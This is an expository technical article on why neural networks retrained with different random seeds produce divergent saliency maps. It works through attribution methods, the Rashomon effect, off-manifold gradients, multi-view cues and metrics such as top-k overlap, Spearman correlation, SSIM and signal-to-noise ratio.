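# Divergent saliency maps from neural networks retrained with different random seeds

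## Saliency maps, training runs and random seeds

A saliency map gives each part of a single input to a neural network a score, which is meant to express how much that part mattered to the network's output. The parts are pixels in a photograph, words in a sentence, or columns in a table of loan applications. Assigning such scores is generally called "feature attribution", and "saliency map" is the usual term for images, where the scores form a heat map. People use these maps to check whether a classifier relies on sensible evidence. Yet an engineer can train the same network twice on the same data, changing only the random seed, which is the number that starts the computer's random generator. The two copies can be equally accurate and still have very different maps for the same input.

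For *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023), Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand trained many copies of ResNet18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers, on Imagenette, a collection of photographs in ten classes such as churches, parachutes and golf balls. Thirty copies with different random starting points reached between 87.4 and 89.1 percent accuracy on images outside the training set. The paper shows two copies' saliency maps for one photograph of a golf ball, with "almost no overlap" between the highlighted areas. The researchers chose these two copies by hand for their variability, so the example shows that maps can differ this much, but not how often they do. They don't report which label each copy gave the photograph, though at that accuracy both probably labeled it "golf ball".

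### From initial weights to a trained network

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it, the weights, which researchers write together as θ. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a technical review, give the general form:

f(x) = Wᵐ φ(Wᵐ⁻¹ φ(… φ(W¹x + b¹) …) + bᵐ⁻¹) + bᵐ

Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds constants b and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function φ. A common choice for φ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called the logit, and the class with the highest logit is the predicted label. The softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of class i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ)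 over all classes j.

Gradient-based maps usually explain the logit rather than the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, noted that the probability of a class can rise only because the scores of the other classes fall. Woerl and colleagues add a mathematical reason, which is that the gradient of a probability (its rate of change as each pixel changes) shrinks to zero as the probability approaches zero or one, so a map of it would fade on the images where the classifier is most confident.

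Training begins with initial weights θ₀, which a random generator draws. The training program then runs small groups of examples, called mini-batches, through the network, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this thousands of times. Woerl and colleagues write the whole procedure as a single function of the initial weights and the training data D:

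θ = T(θ₀, D)

The initial weights θ₀ are drawn at random, and the training procedure T makes further random choices. A training run is one complete execution of T, from θ₀ to θ. Retrained networks here share an architecture and a dataset and differ only in the initial draw and the random choices made during training.

A computer's random number generator is deterministic, so the same seed always yields the same sequence of numbers. The seed therefore fixes the initial weights, the order of the training examples (and so which examples share a mini-batch), and the dropout masks, if the network uses dropout. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network does not come to depend on a few of them. Programs often draw all of this from one seed, but they can use separate seeds. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon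 Effect in Machine Learning*, gave the weights, data order and dropout a seed each. To isolate the effect of the initial weights, for example, they trained 100 networks with weight seeds 1 to 100 and kept the other two seeds at zero.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network on a smaller, specific task. Most of the initial weights θ₀ then come from an earlier run and are the same in every copy. Chance still determines the order of the new data, the dropout masks and the initial weights of any layer added for the new task. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used an early, restricted form of fine-tuning. They took a network trained on 1.3 million photographs and retrained only its final softmax classifier for two smaller image collections. In such a setup, only that last layer can differ between runs.

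### Attribution methods

Woerl and colleagues define a saliency method as a function S that takes a trained network and an input x and returns one number for each entry of x. The map for a trained network f_θ is therefore S(f_θ, x), where θ = T(θ₀, D). The seed affects the map through the network, even if S itself is deterministic.

It is harder to say which function S should be. Wang and colleagues note that a map has as many unknowns as the input has features, but only one output to constrain them, so infinitely many maps could divide up the same output. Every method therefore has to add its own idea of what "importance" means. Six methods recur in research on retrained networks.

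The input gradient is the oldest of the six and takes the least computation. Simonyan and colleagues approximated the network near the given image with a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A pixel's score is therefore the absolute value of the derivative of the logit with respect to that pixel, or the largest such value across the channels of a colour image. One backward pass computes the whole map.

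Gradients have a blind spot where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x): as x goes from 0 to 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, yet the gradient at 2 is zero, so x gets no credit. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the input:

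IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

Grad-CAM works further inside the network. A convolutional network, the usual type for images, computes small grids called feature maps, each showing where some visual pattern occurs. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) averaged the gradient of the logit across the cells of each feature map in the last convolutional layer. They then summed the maps, weighted by these averages, and kept only the positive part. The result is coarse, a grid of 14 by 14 cells for the networks VGG and AlexNet.

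Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball in the picture was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball".

LIME also alters the input, but at random. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin describe in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), it divides an image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of patches, and records the classifier's output for each altered copy. It then fits a linear model with few terms to these outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions.

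SHAP scores features using the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. The version in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) starts from the model's average output, reveals the features one at a time, and records how much the expected output changes at each step. A feature's score is the average change when it is revealed, taken over all possible orders. The number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature, so exact values are rarely practical to compute, and software estimates them from samples or with a weighted regression called Kernel SHAP.

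### Three ways for two maps to differ

Two saliency maps of the same photograph can differ for reasons that have nothing to do with retraining.

A randomised method can give different maps when applied twice to the same network. LIME draws new altered copies of the input each time, and sampled SHAP values depend on the sample. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this noise because of how it weights the samples. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), however, argues that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. The variation due to sampling comes from the estimate, and more samples reduce it.

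Two methods can also disagree about one network, with no chance involved. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the function min(x₁, x₂), a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients follow the straight line between the two points, where x₁ is always the smaller number, so they give x₁ all the credit. The Shapley calculation changes one variable at a time. If x₁ changes first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ changes, so x₂ gets all the credit. In the opposite order, x₁ gets it. Averaging the two orders gives each variable half the credit. The function is completely known, and both answers follow correctly from their definitions. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective".

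To measure divergence between retrained networks, a researcher keeps the method, its settings and the photograph the same and changes only the network. If LIME gives different maps for two retrained networks, some of the difference may be sampling noise, and the researcher has to repeat LIME on a single network to find out how much. The input gradient and integrated gradients (with a fixed baseline) have no sampling noise. They also have a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance, which means that two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same map, even if their weights differ. So if two networks have different input gradients for the golf ball photograph, they must compute different functions, even if their outputs for that photograph are identical. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the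 layers by fixed rules, lacks this property and can give different maps to two networks that compute the same function.

### The Rashomon set

The observation that equally good models can rely on different variables is older than saliency maps for deep networks. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) named it the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses tell very different stories about the same facts. His simplest illustration is a linear regression limited to five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and often many of the resulting equations have an error within one percent of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three such equations. Only one variable, x₈, appears in more than one of them, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other.

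He also reported, in two sentences and without further detail, that he had trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, each time from new random weights. He found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, each of which "gave a different picture". Rudin (2025) notes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that when many different models are equally good, statisticians cannot determine which one generated their data.

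The Rashomon set makes the idea exact. Apicella and colleagues, who credit the notion to work by Fisher and co-authors from 2019, define it as

R_ε = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }

where F is the class of models under consideration, L(f) the error of model f, L* the lowest error in the class, and ε a tolerance that the researcher chooses. Nobody can list this set for a neural network, because the possible weights form a continuum. Researchers instead train a pool of networks and keep those within ε of the best one in the pool, which gives an "empirical" Rashomon set. It contains only networks that the training procedure happens to reach, and its size depends heavily on the tolerance. A tolerance of 1.7 percentage points of accuracy would admit all thirty of the Imagenette classifiers, and a tolerance of one point would shut out at least the weakest. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in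 *Rashomon in the Streets*, trained 116 graph neural networks to predict a car's actions from traffic scenes and kept those with at least 95 percent of the best one's performance. Only 32 qualified. Retraining alone, then, does not guarantee a place in the Rashomon set.

Networks in the set can give the same image different labels. Two classifiers that are each right on 88 percent of images may fail on different ones, so they could in principle disagree on as many as 24 percent of all images. They can also give an image the same label while their saliency maps highlight different parts of it. Apicella and colleagues treat these two kinds of disagreement as separate dimensions of the Rashomon effect, and they compare maps only between networks that give the input the same label.

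That restriction matters because a saliency map depends on the class being explained as well as on the image. Using a single network and a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues obtained a Grad-CAM map over the cat for the class "cat" and one over the dog for the class "dog". If one retrained network labels such a photograph "cat" and another labels it "dog", their maps for those labels will probably diverge even if both networks respond to cats and dogs in the same way.

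## Why networks with the same predictions can have different saliency maps

A model with only two weights is enough to show how networks can agree on an output and still have different saliency maps.

### Two features that are always equal

Suppose a table has two identical columns, x₁ and x₂, and a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has to learn their sum. In a row where both columns hold the number t, the model's output is (w₁ + w₂)t and the target is 2t, so any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit the data perfectly. These pairs of weights form a straight line, and the data give no reason to prefer any point on it.

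The starting point determines where on the line training ends. If the error is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)²t², its derivatives with respect to w₁ and w₂ are both (w₁ + w₂ − 2)t². Gradient descent therefore changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference w₁ − w₂ stays constant. A run that starts at (0.8, −0.4) raises the sum from 0.4 to 2 by adding 0.8 to each weight, and ends at (1.6, 0.4). A run that starts at (−0.5, 0.5) adds 1 to each and ends at (0.5, 1.5).

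Both models score the input (1, 1) as 2. The input gradient of a linear model is its weights, so the first model's map gives x₁ four times as much credit as x₂, and the second model's map gives x₂ three times as much as x₁. Integrated gradients from a baseline of (0, 0) yield the same numbers, as does occlusion if it replaces a column with zero. Shapley values are an exception under Lundberg and Lee's original definition, which uses the expected output given the features revealed so far. Each feature determines the other, so whichever is revealed first gets all the credit, and averaging over both orders gives an even split for both models. In practice, software often estimates that expectation as if the features were independent, and then the Shapley values follow the weights again.

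The two models are different functions. For the input (1, 0), one returns 1.6 and the other returns 0.5. No such row occurs in the data, so a test set drawn from the same source would not show the difference.

A small penalty on the size of the weights removes this freedom. The usual penalty, called weight decay or L2 regularization, adds λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the error, where λ is a small positive number. The sum of squares is 2.72 at (1.6, 0.4), 2.5 at (0.5, 1.5) and 2 at (1, 1), which is its lowest value on the line. The penalised problem therefore has a single best solution, with two equal weights slightly below 1, and gradient descent approaches it from any start. This can be slow. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the difference between the weights takes about 350 steps to halve, so after a short run the weights still depend partly on their starting values.

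Without the penalty, the error is convex but can have the same minimum value at many different weight settings. The penalty adds curvature, which leaves only one minimum. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) includes the same observation for convex training problems in general. A kernel method, which fits a linear model to fixed transformations of the input, has a single global minimum if it includes such a penalty, so the random seed does not affect the result.

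Neural networks lose this guarantee because the weights of one layer multiply those of the next. For simplicity, suppose each feature passes through two equal weights in a row, so that f(x) = u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂. The effective weights are u₁² and u₂², which must again add up to 2. Gradient descent multiplies u₁ and u₂ by the same factor at every step, which preserves their ratio instead of their difference. Effective weights that start at 0.04 and 0.01 grow to 1.6 and 0.4, while those that start at 0.01 and 0.03 grow to 0.5 and 1.5. Between the two runs, each effective weight differs by at most 0.03 at the start and by 1.1 at the end. Weight decay doesn't help, because the penalty on u₁ and u₂ is λ(u₁² + u₂²), which equals 2λ at every perfect fit.

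Real features are rarely exact copies of each other, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by three independent researchers, extends the problem to features that are merely correlated. It concerns rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, rather than maps of single inputs. A faithful ranking follows the model's own attributions, a stable one stays the same after retraining, and a complete one puts every pair of features in order. If one training run yields a model that relies more on income than on debt, and another yields an equally good model that relies more on debt, a faithful ranking has to change between the two and so cannot be stable. The only way to avoid this conflict is to declare a tie, but then the ranking is not complete.

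The four-line proof depends mostly on its premise that training can yield both kinds of model. Caraker and colleagues derive this premise from symmetry when the two features are interchangeable in the data. How strongly a single model favours one feature depends on the type of model. For gradient-boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues give an idealised ratio between the favoured feature and the other of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the features, or about 2.8 for ρ = 0.8. For neural networks, the ratio depends on the initial weights, as in the two-column table.

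### The same labels with arbitrary gradients

Networks with the same predictions can have different saliency maps even when the data has no redundant columns. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) proved a theorem about binary classifiers that makes no assumption about the data. Such a classifier labels each input x by the sign of a score h(x), and its decision boundary is the set of points where the label changes. The theorem covers any such classifier and any unrelated function g that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable (smooth except at kinks). For any ε > 0, there is a second classifier that gives every input the same label as the first, and whose score has the same gradient as g at every point more than ε/2 from the boundary.

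The proof constructs the second classifier, which a one-dimensional example can illustrate. Let h(x) = x, so that positive numbers get the label +1 and negative numbers −1, and let g(x) = sin x, which stays between −1 and 1. The second classifier's score is sin x + 2 for positive x, which is always positive, and sin x − 2 for negative x, which is always negative. Adding a constant doesn't change a slope, so the score has the same gradient as sin x on both sides of zero.

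The two pieces don't meet at zero, where one has the value 2 and the other −2. Close to the boundary, the construction therefore multiplies each piece by a factor that falls to zero. With ε = 0.2 the result is

ĥ(x) = (sin x + 2) × min(1, |x|/0.1) for x > 0

ĥ(x) = (sin x − 2) × min(1, |x|/0.1) for x < 0

and ĥ(0) = 0. At x = 3 both classifiers give the label +1, but the slope of h is 1 and the slope of ĥ is cos 3, about −0.99. According to the first gradient, a larger x would make the classifier more confident in its label, and according to the second it would make it less so. With many features, the procedure is the same for each region of equal labels: shift g up until it is positive throughout the region, or down until it is negative, and damp it near the edges. If g is the sine of a single corner pixel's brightness, the resulting cat detector has a gradient map that, away from the boundary,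 highlights that corner and nothing else.

The theorem guarantees only that the two classifiers assign the same labels. At x = 100, h is 100 and ĥ is about 1.5, so their confidence would be very different. The theorem also proves only that such pairs exist. It doesn't involve a training set, a loss or gradient descent, so it doesn't give the probability that two random seeds will lead to such a pair, and it would be strange for training to produce a score that follows a sine wave. Black and colleagues write only that the theorem "points to the possibility" of such differences between models of similar quality, and they looked for evidence of them in trained networks separately.

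### Directions in which the data do not vary

Training might produce such pairs partly because the data constrain a network in only some directions. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black in every image, and the usual files store black as 0. Gradient descent changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. If a fully connected network receives these values directly, the weights on a corner pixel keep their random initial values unless weight decay shrinks them. These weights don't affect the output for any digit, because they always multiply zero. But they do affect the input gradient, which measures how the output would change if the corner pixel became slightly brighter.

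Most unused directions are combinations of pixels rather than single pixels, so researchers picture real data as lying on or near a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible inputs. In the two-column table, the surface is the line x₁ = x₂, and w₁ − w₂ measures the model's slope across that line. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 153 directions account for 95 percent of the variance in MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, and that 216 directions account for the same share in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. These figures give a rough indication of how thin the surface is for images.

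A classifier's gradient has a part that runs along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. If two classifiers have the same output everywhere on the surface, their gradients must agree along it, but the perpendicular parts can be anything. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a surface of d dimensions in a space of D, any classifier has a counterpart with identical outputs on the surface and a gradient map that matches a freely chosen target with a mean squared error of at most d/D. If d is 200 and D is 3,000, that is less than 0.07, on a scale where no single attribution can be off by more than 1. Unlike the sine-wave classifier, the counterpart matches the original's scores on all data as well as its labels.

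Their simplest case resembles the two-column table. A bank scores loan applicants with weights of 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income, and the gradient reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds a column for tax, which is always 0.4 times income, and changes the weights to 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax. The income and tax terms add up to 0.1 times income, so every applicant gets the same score as before, but the map now shows income and tax as far more important than gender.

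Anders and colleagues did the same with image classifiers, which they trained to keep the outputs of an existing network while producing gradient maps in the shape of the number 42. The accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. Because the training objective rewarded these odd maps, the experiment shows how much maps can differ among networks that fit the data, but not how much they differ by chance. Anders and colleagues say only that, in ordinary training, the perpendicular components are "essentially chosen at random".

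Melamed and colleagues proved something close to this for a small network. It has one hidden layer of ReLU units with trainable weights, a fixed output layer, and training data that lie exactly on a flat surface through the origin. Each training step changes a unit's weights by a combination of training inputs, and such a combination lies on the surface too. The perpendicular part of every weight vector therefore stays at its initial value. With d inputs, ℓ of them perpendicular directions, and k of the m hidden units active, the perpendicular part of the gradient has, with high probability, a length of at least

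√(kℓ / 2md)

If half of the units are active and half of the directions are perpendicular, this is about 0.35. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (Melamed and Caruana, 2023) estimates that the gradient along the surface is typically of order 1/√d, or about 0.02 for 3,072 inputs, up to a constant factor. So in this model, most of the gradient map is left over from the initial weights. Melamed and colleagues also show that smaller initial weights or sufficiently strong L2 regularization make the network less sensitive in the perpendicular directions.

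Melamed and Caruana applied the argument to retraining. For two networks of this kind with different initial weights, they proved that the perpendicular parts of the gradients for the same input point in almost unrelated directions. The cosine of the angle between them is at most of order 1/√ℓ, whereas parallel gradients would have a cosine of 1. They then used retraining to clean up explanations of text classifiers. Their method trains several extra networks, discards words with very large gradients, and keeps those whose gradients point in similar directions across the networks. For a negative review of a Steven Seagal film, the words with the largest gradients in a single network were neutral, while the new method selected phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible plot". These examples are only illustrative, and the theorem covers only the simplified network.

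An earlier experiment suggests that deeper networks behave differently. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, compared the gradient at every pixel before and after training on four image benchmarks. The two were uncorrelated, and the gradients after training were at least ten times as large, so noise left over from initialization can't make up most of them. Their standard training recipe includes weight decay, which shrinks this noise. They attribute the poor quality of the maps to training itself. In one of their datasets, each image contains an informative digit and a meaningless patch, stacked in random order. The gradient maps highlighted both the digit and the patch, but when the digit was always on top, they highlighted only the digit. The networks had learned to respond to both positions, regardless of which one held the digit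 in a given image.

Measurements in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) fit with this. At initialization, the gradients aligned with the surface of the data no better than chance. Alignment improved quickly in the first steps of training, then deteriorated as the network fitted the labels more closely. So the part of a deep network's gradient perpendicular to that surface seems to come largely from later training. It may still differ between seeds, because a different starting point and data order lead training along a different path. Shah and colleagues didn't test this, since they compared gradients before and after training rather than between two runs.

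The off-surface argument applies most directly to the input gradient. Anders and colleagues also proved it for the gradient multiplied by the input and for one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, and the integrated gradients maps of their manipulated networks also showed the number 42. Occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP take no derivatives, but they also depend on how the network responds away from the data, because they test it on altered inputs, such as a photograph with a grey square in it, that are no longer natural photographs. Anders and colleagues did not examine Grad-CAM, which averages gradients over many positions, so some of the noise may cancel.

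As a remedy, they also proposed estimating the surface around an image, for instance from its nearest neighbours in the training set, and keeping only the part of the map that runs along it. After this projection, the maps of the original and manipulated networks looked alike. The same projection could be used to test retrained networks. If their maps still diverge afterwards, off-surface gradients do not fully explain the divergence.

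### Classes with several sufficient cues

Allen-Zhu and Li describe a cause that such a projection would not remove. A car in a photograph usually has visible headlights, wheels and windows, and any one of these is enough to identify it. In their simplest version, called multi-view data, each of two classes has two such cues. Eighty percent of the images contain both cues of the correct class, 10 percent contain only the first, and 10 percent contain only the second.

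A network trained on these images soon learns one cue for each class. With that cue it classifies 90 percent of the training images by a wide margin, and those images then contribute almost nothing to further changes in the weights. Too few images remain for it to learn the other cue, so it memorises them from incidental noise. It ends with 100 percent accuracy on the training images and 90 percent on new ones. The initial weights decide which cue it learns, with a probability of one half for each, much as in the two-layer example above, where a small initial lead grew into a large one. Two networks with equal accuracy therefore have an even chance of relying on different cues for cars, and if they do, one map will highlight a car's wheels and the other its headlights.

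Allen-Zhu and Li proved a version of this for a two-layer convolutional network with many classes. As evidence that real networks behave similarly, they show heat maps of some car photographs for ten copies of ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier, trained with different seeds. The heat maps highlight different parts of the cars from one copy to another. These examples illustrate the idea but don't measure how often it happens.

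Allen-Zhu and Li's other evidence is indirect. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, single copies of ResNet-34 averaged 71.7 percent accuracy, and averaging the outputs of ten copies raised accuracy to 76.9 percent. Since the copies were almost equally accurate, Allen-Zhu and Li argue that the gain comes from combining different cues and not from outvoting a few bad runs. On artificial data without distinct cues, averaging brought no such gain, although those networks also had different seeds. In another experiment, they took the feature maps from the middle of a trained network and trained new networks on only an eighth of them. For one wide network, accuracy fell only from 81.2 to 80.1 percent, so the feature maps contained the information needed to classify most images several times over.

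Even when the data contain redundant cues, networks trained from different seeds may rely on the same ones. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, wanted a set of equally accurate networks that used different evidence, and they note that different initial weights do "not always suffice" for this. They added a penalty to the training objective that pushes the networks' input gradients to be perpendicular to one another. With this penalty alone, the gradients could have differed only off the surface of the data, leaving the networks with identical predictions for natural images, so they added a second penalty to keep the gradients close to that surface. Using both penalties, they obtained three networks for answering questions about images that gave the same answers on most of the data but whose Grad-CAM maps highlighted different objects.

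If two networks rely on different cues, any method that measures their responses accurately should produce different maps, including occlusion and Grad-CAM. Covering a car's wheels, for example, lowers the score of the network that depends on them and hardly affects the other. The two networks can also disagree about the label of an ordinary photograph in which one cue is missing, such as a car seen from the front with its wheels out of view, whereas networks that differ only off the surface of the data agree on every natural photograph.

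## How the difference between two saliency maps is measured

Two maps can agree by one measure and disagree by another. Suppose a lender trains a network twice and computes each network's attributions for the same loan applicant. A positive score means that the column counted towards approval, and a negative score means that it counted against. The numbers in brackets rank the scores by size, ignoring sign.

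| Column | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.60 (1) | 0.30 (3) |
| Debt | −0.40 (2) | 0.50 (1) |
| Savings | 0.30 (3) | 0.10 (5) |
| Years in job | 0.20 (4) | 0.40 (2) |
| Age | 0.10 (5) | 0.05 (6) |
| Rent | 0.05 (6) | −0.20 (4) |

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what counts as a disagreement between two attributions of the same prediction. Twenty-one said that the attributions disagree if their top features differ, and they usually looked at the top five to ten. Nineteen mentioned differences in sign, and 18 mentioned differences in the order of the top features. Almost none wanted to compare the scores themselves, because different methods use different scales. The interviews were about several methods applied to one model. Retrained networks explained by a single method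 are easier to compare, but their scales can still differ. If one network's logits are all twice as large as another's, its input gradients are also twice as large, even though both networks assign the same labels.

### Top-k overlap

The simplest measure takes the k highest-scored features of each map, T₁ and T₂, and counts how many they share:

overlap = |T₁ ∩ T₂| / k

For the applicant and k = 3, the sets are {income, debt, savings} and {debt, years in job, income}, so the overlap is 2/3. This has to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. If the second map is random, each feature in T₁ has a probability of k/d of also being in T₂, where d is the number of features. The expected number of shared features is k × k/d, and dividing by k gives an expected overlap of k/d. With k = 3 and six features, the expected overlap is 1/2, and half of all random pairs of maps share at least two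 of their top three features.

It follows that the top 10 percent of two random maps overlap by 10 percent on average, whatever the number of features. Apicella and colleagues suggest instead that accidental agreement is more likely for CIFAR-10, where the top 10 percent is 307 of 3,072 values, than for a table, where it is a handful of columns. Two random CIFAR-10 maps will almost certainly have some of their top values in common, but the expected overlap is the same as for a table. The overlap varies more from pair to pair when there are fewer features. For CIFAR-10, nearly all random pairs overlap by between 7 and 13 percent. In a table of 21 columns, the top 10 percent is two columns, and about 19 percent of random pairs share at least one of them, which is an overlap of at least 50 percent.

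The k/d rule assumes that every feature is equally likely to score highly. This is doubtful for images, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. If the top 10 percent of every map fell in the central half of the picture, two otherwise random maps would overlap by 20 percent rather than 10 percent.

Distances between real maps can provide a more realistic baseline. *Interpretability of deep neural networks at the model level* (Martins, 2021), a master's thesis on image classifiers, compares the distance between different networks' maps of one image with the distance between one network's maps of different images. If the two distances are about equal, changing the network alters the map about as much as changing the image does. However, this baseline depends on the images used, because maps of similar, centred faces will be closer to each other than maps of varied street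 scenes.

Top-k overlap ignores the order and sign of the shared features, so Krishna and colleagues add stricter versions. Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both maps. In the example, only income qualifies, which gives 1/3. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both rankings, which gives 0. Programs also differ in which scores they count as high. Krishna and colleagues rank features by the size of their scores regardless of sign, while the formula in Apicella and colleagues takes the highest values. Under the second rule, debt is no longer in the first network's top three.

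For images, the measure also doesn't account for the distance between highlighted pixels. If both maps highlight the edge of a golf ball with a line one pixel wide, and one line is a pixel further left, the overlap can be zero although a viewer would see the same edge.

### Rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole ranking. If no scores are tied and Dᵢ is the difference between feature i's ranks in the two maps, then

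ρ = 1 − 6 ΣDᵢ² / (d(d² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for random ones. For the applicant, the squared rank differences add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − 108/210, or about 0.49. With only six features, ρ for random rankings has a standard deviation of 1/√5, about 0.45, so this result is weak evidence of agreement.

Because every rank counts equally, features that hardly matter can dominate the rank correlation, ρ. If two maps rank 100 features identically except that the first ten places are swapped as a block with the next ten, the top-10 overlap is zero but ρ is 0.99. If instead the first ten places are identical and the other 90 are in random order, the overlap is 100 percent but ρ is only about 0.27. Most pixels of a photograph are background, so a low rank correlation between image maps may reflect disagreement about parts of the picture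 that neither network uses much. To avoid this, Krishna and colleagues calculate the correlation only for a set of features that the user chooses.

A related measure is pairwise rank agreement, which *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) defines as the share of feature pairs that both maps put in the same order. In the loan example, the maps agree on 10 of 15 pairs, compared with the half expected by chance. Caraker and colleagues instead measure the flip rate of a single pair of features, which is how often two retrained models put the pair in opposite orders. The flip rate is about 50 percent if the order is random, and they treat a pair as unstable if its rate exceeds 10 percent.

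### Structural similarity

Structural similarity was designed to judge how alike two images look. A program moves a small window across both maps and compares the patterns inside it:

SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + a)(2c + b) / ((m₁² + m₂² + a)(v₁ + v₂ + b))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average scores in the window, v₁ and v₂ their variances, and c the covariance, which is positive if the two maps tend to be bright in the same places. The small constants a and b prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and a score of 1 means the maps are identical.

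Suppose a window of four pixels has the values (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2) in the first map. If the second map has (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8), the averages and variances are the same but the covariance is negative, so the similarity score is close to −1. If the second map has the original pattern at half the contrast, (0.65, 0.65, 0.35, 0.35), the score is about 0.8. The score therefore also depends on how a program rescales the maps before comparing them.

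Empty areas inflate the structural similarity index (SSIM). In a window where both maps are zero, only the constants in the formula remain, and the result is exactly 1. Two maps that each highlight 5 percent of a picture and are zero elsewhere can therefore score about 0.9 even if they have no highlighted pixels in common. This matters most for methods such as Grad-CAM that set negative scores to zero.

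### Signal-to-noise ratio

Woerl and colleagues measure the variation across a whole group of retrained networks. For one photograph, they average all the networks' maps pixel by pixel, which gives the mean map μ. They also compute each pixel's standard deviation across the networks, which gives a map of the spread, σ. The ratio compares the lengths of the two, where the length of a map is the square root of the sum of its squared scores:

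SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

Suppose an image has two pixels, and half of all retrained networks give them the scores (3, 1) while the other half give (1, 3). The mean map is (2, 2), the spread is (1, 1), and the ratio of mean to spread is 2.

A ratio of 2 is hard to picture, but it can be converted into the typical similarity of two single maps. The conversion is a calculation from the definition, not a result that Woerl and colleagues report. Write each network's map as μ plus a deviation of its own. The deviations average to zero and are independent between networks, so the expected product of two maps (multiply them pixel by pixel and add up) is ‖μ‖². The expected squared length of one map is ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖². The cosine of the angle between two maps is their product divided by both lengths, so if the maps are about equally long,

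cosine ≈ ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖²) = SNR² / (1 + SNR²)

In the two-pixel example this gives 4/5. A direct calculation gives the same value. Two networks of the same kind have a cosine of 1 and two of different kinds have a cosine of 0.6. Both cases are equally likely, so the average is 0.8. For a ResNet18 trained on Imagenette, Woerl and colleagues measured average ratios of 0.59 for the input gradient and 2.36 for Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, which correspond to cosines of about 0.26 and 0.85.

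The two cosines have different chance levels, however. Gradients can be positive or negative, so unrelated gradient maps have a cosine near zero. Unrelated maps with only positive scores have a higher cosine because their averages are above zero. If every pixel received a random score drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the cosine between two maps would be about 0.75. Grad-CAM in its usual form keeps only positive values, which may partly explain why it has a higher cosine than the gradient. Subtracting each map's average score before the comparison would remove this effect.

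The number of networks also affects the ratio. The average of 30 maps of pure noise, with positive and negative scores, is not exactly zero, so the ratio would still be about 0.18. For the same reason, Woerl and colleagues found that the length of the mean map fell as they added networks and then levelled off. Correcting for this lowers the cosine for the input gradient from 0.26 to about 0.24, so the error with 30 networks is small.

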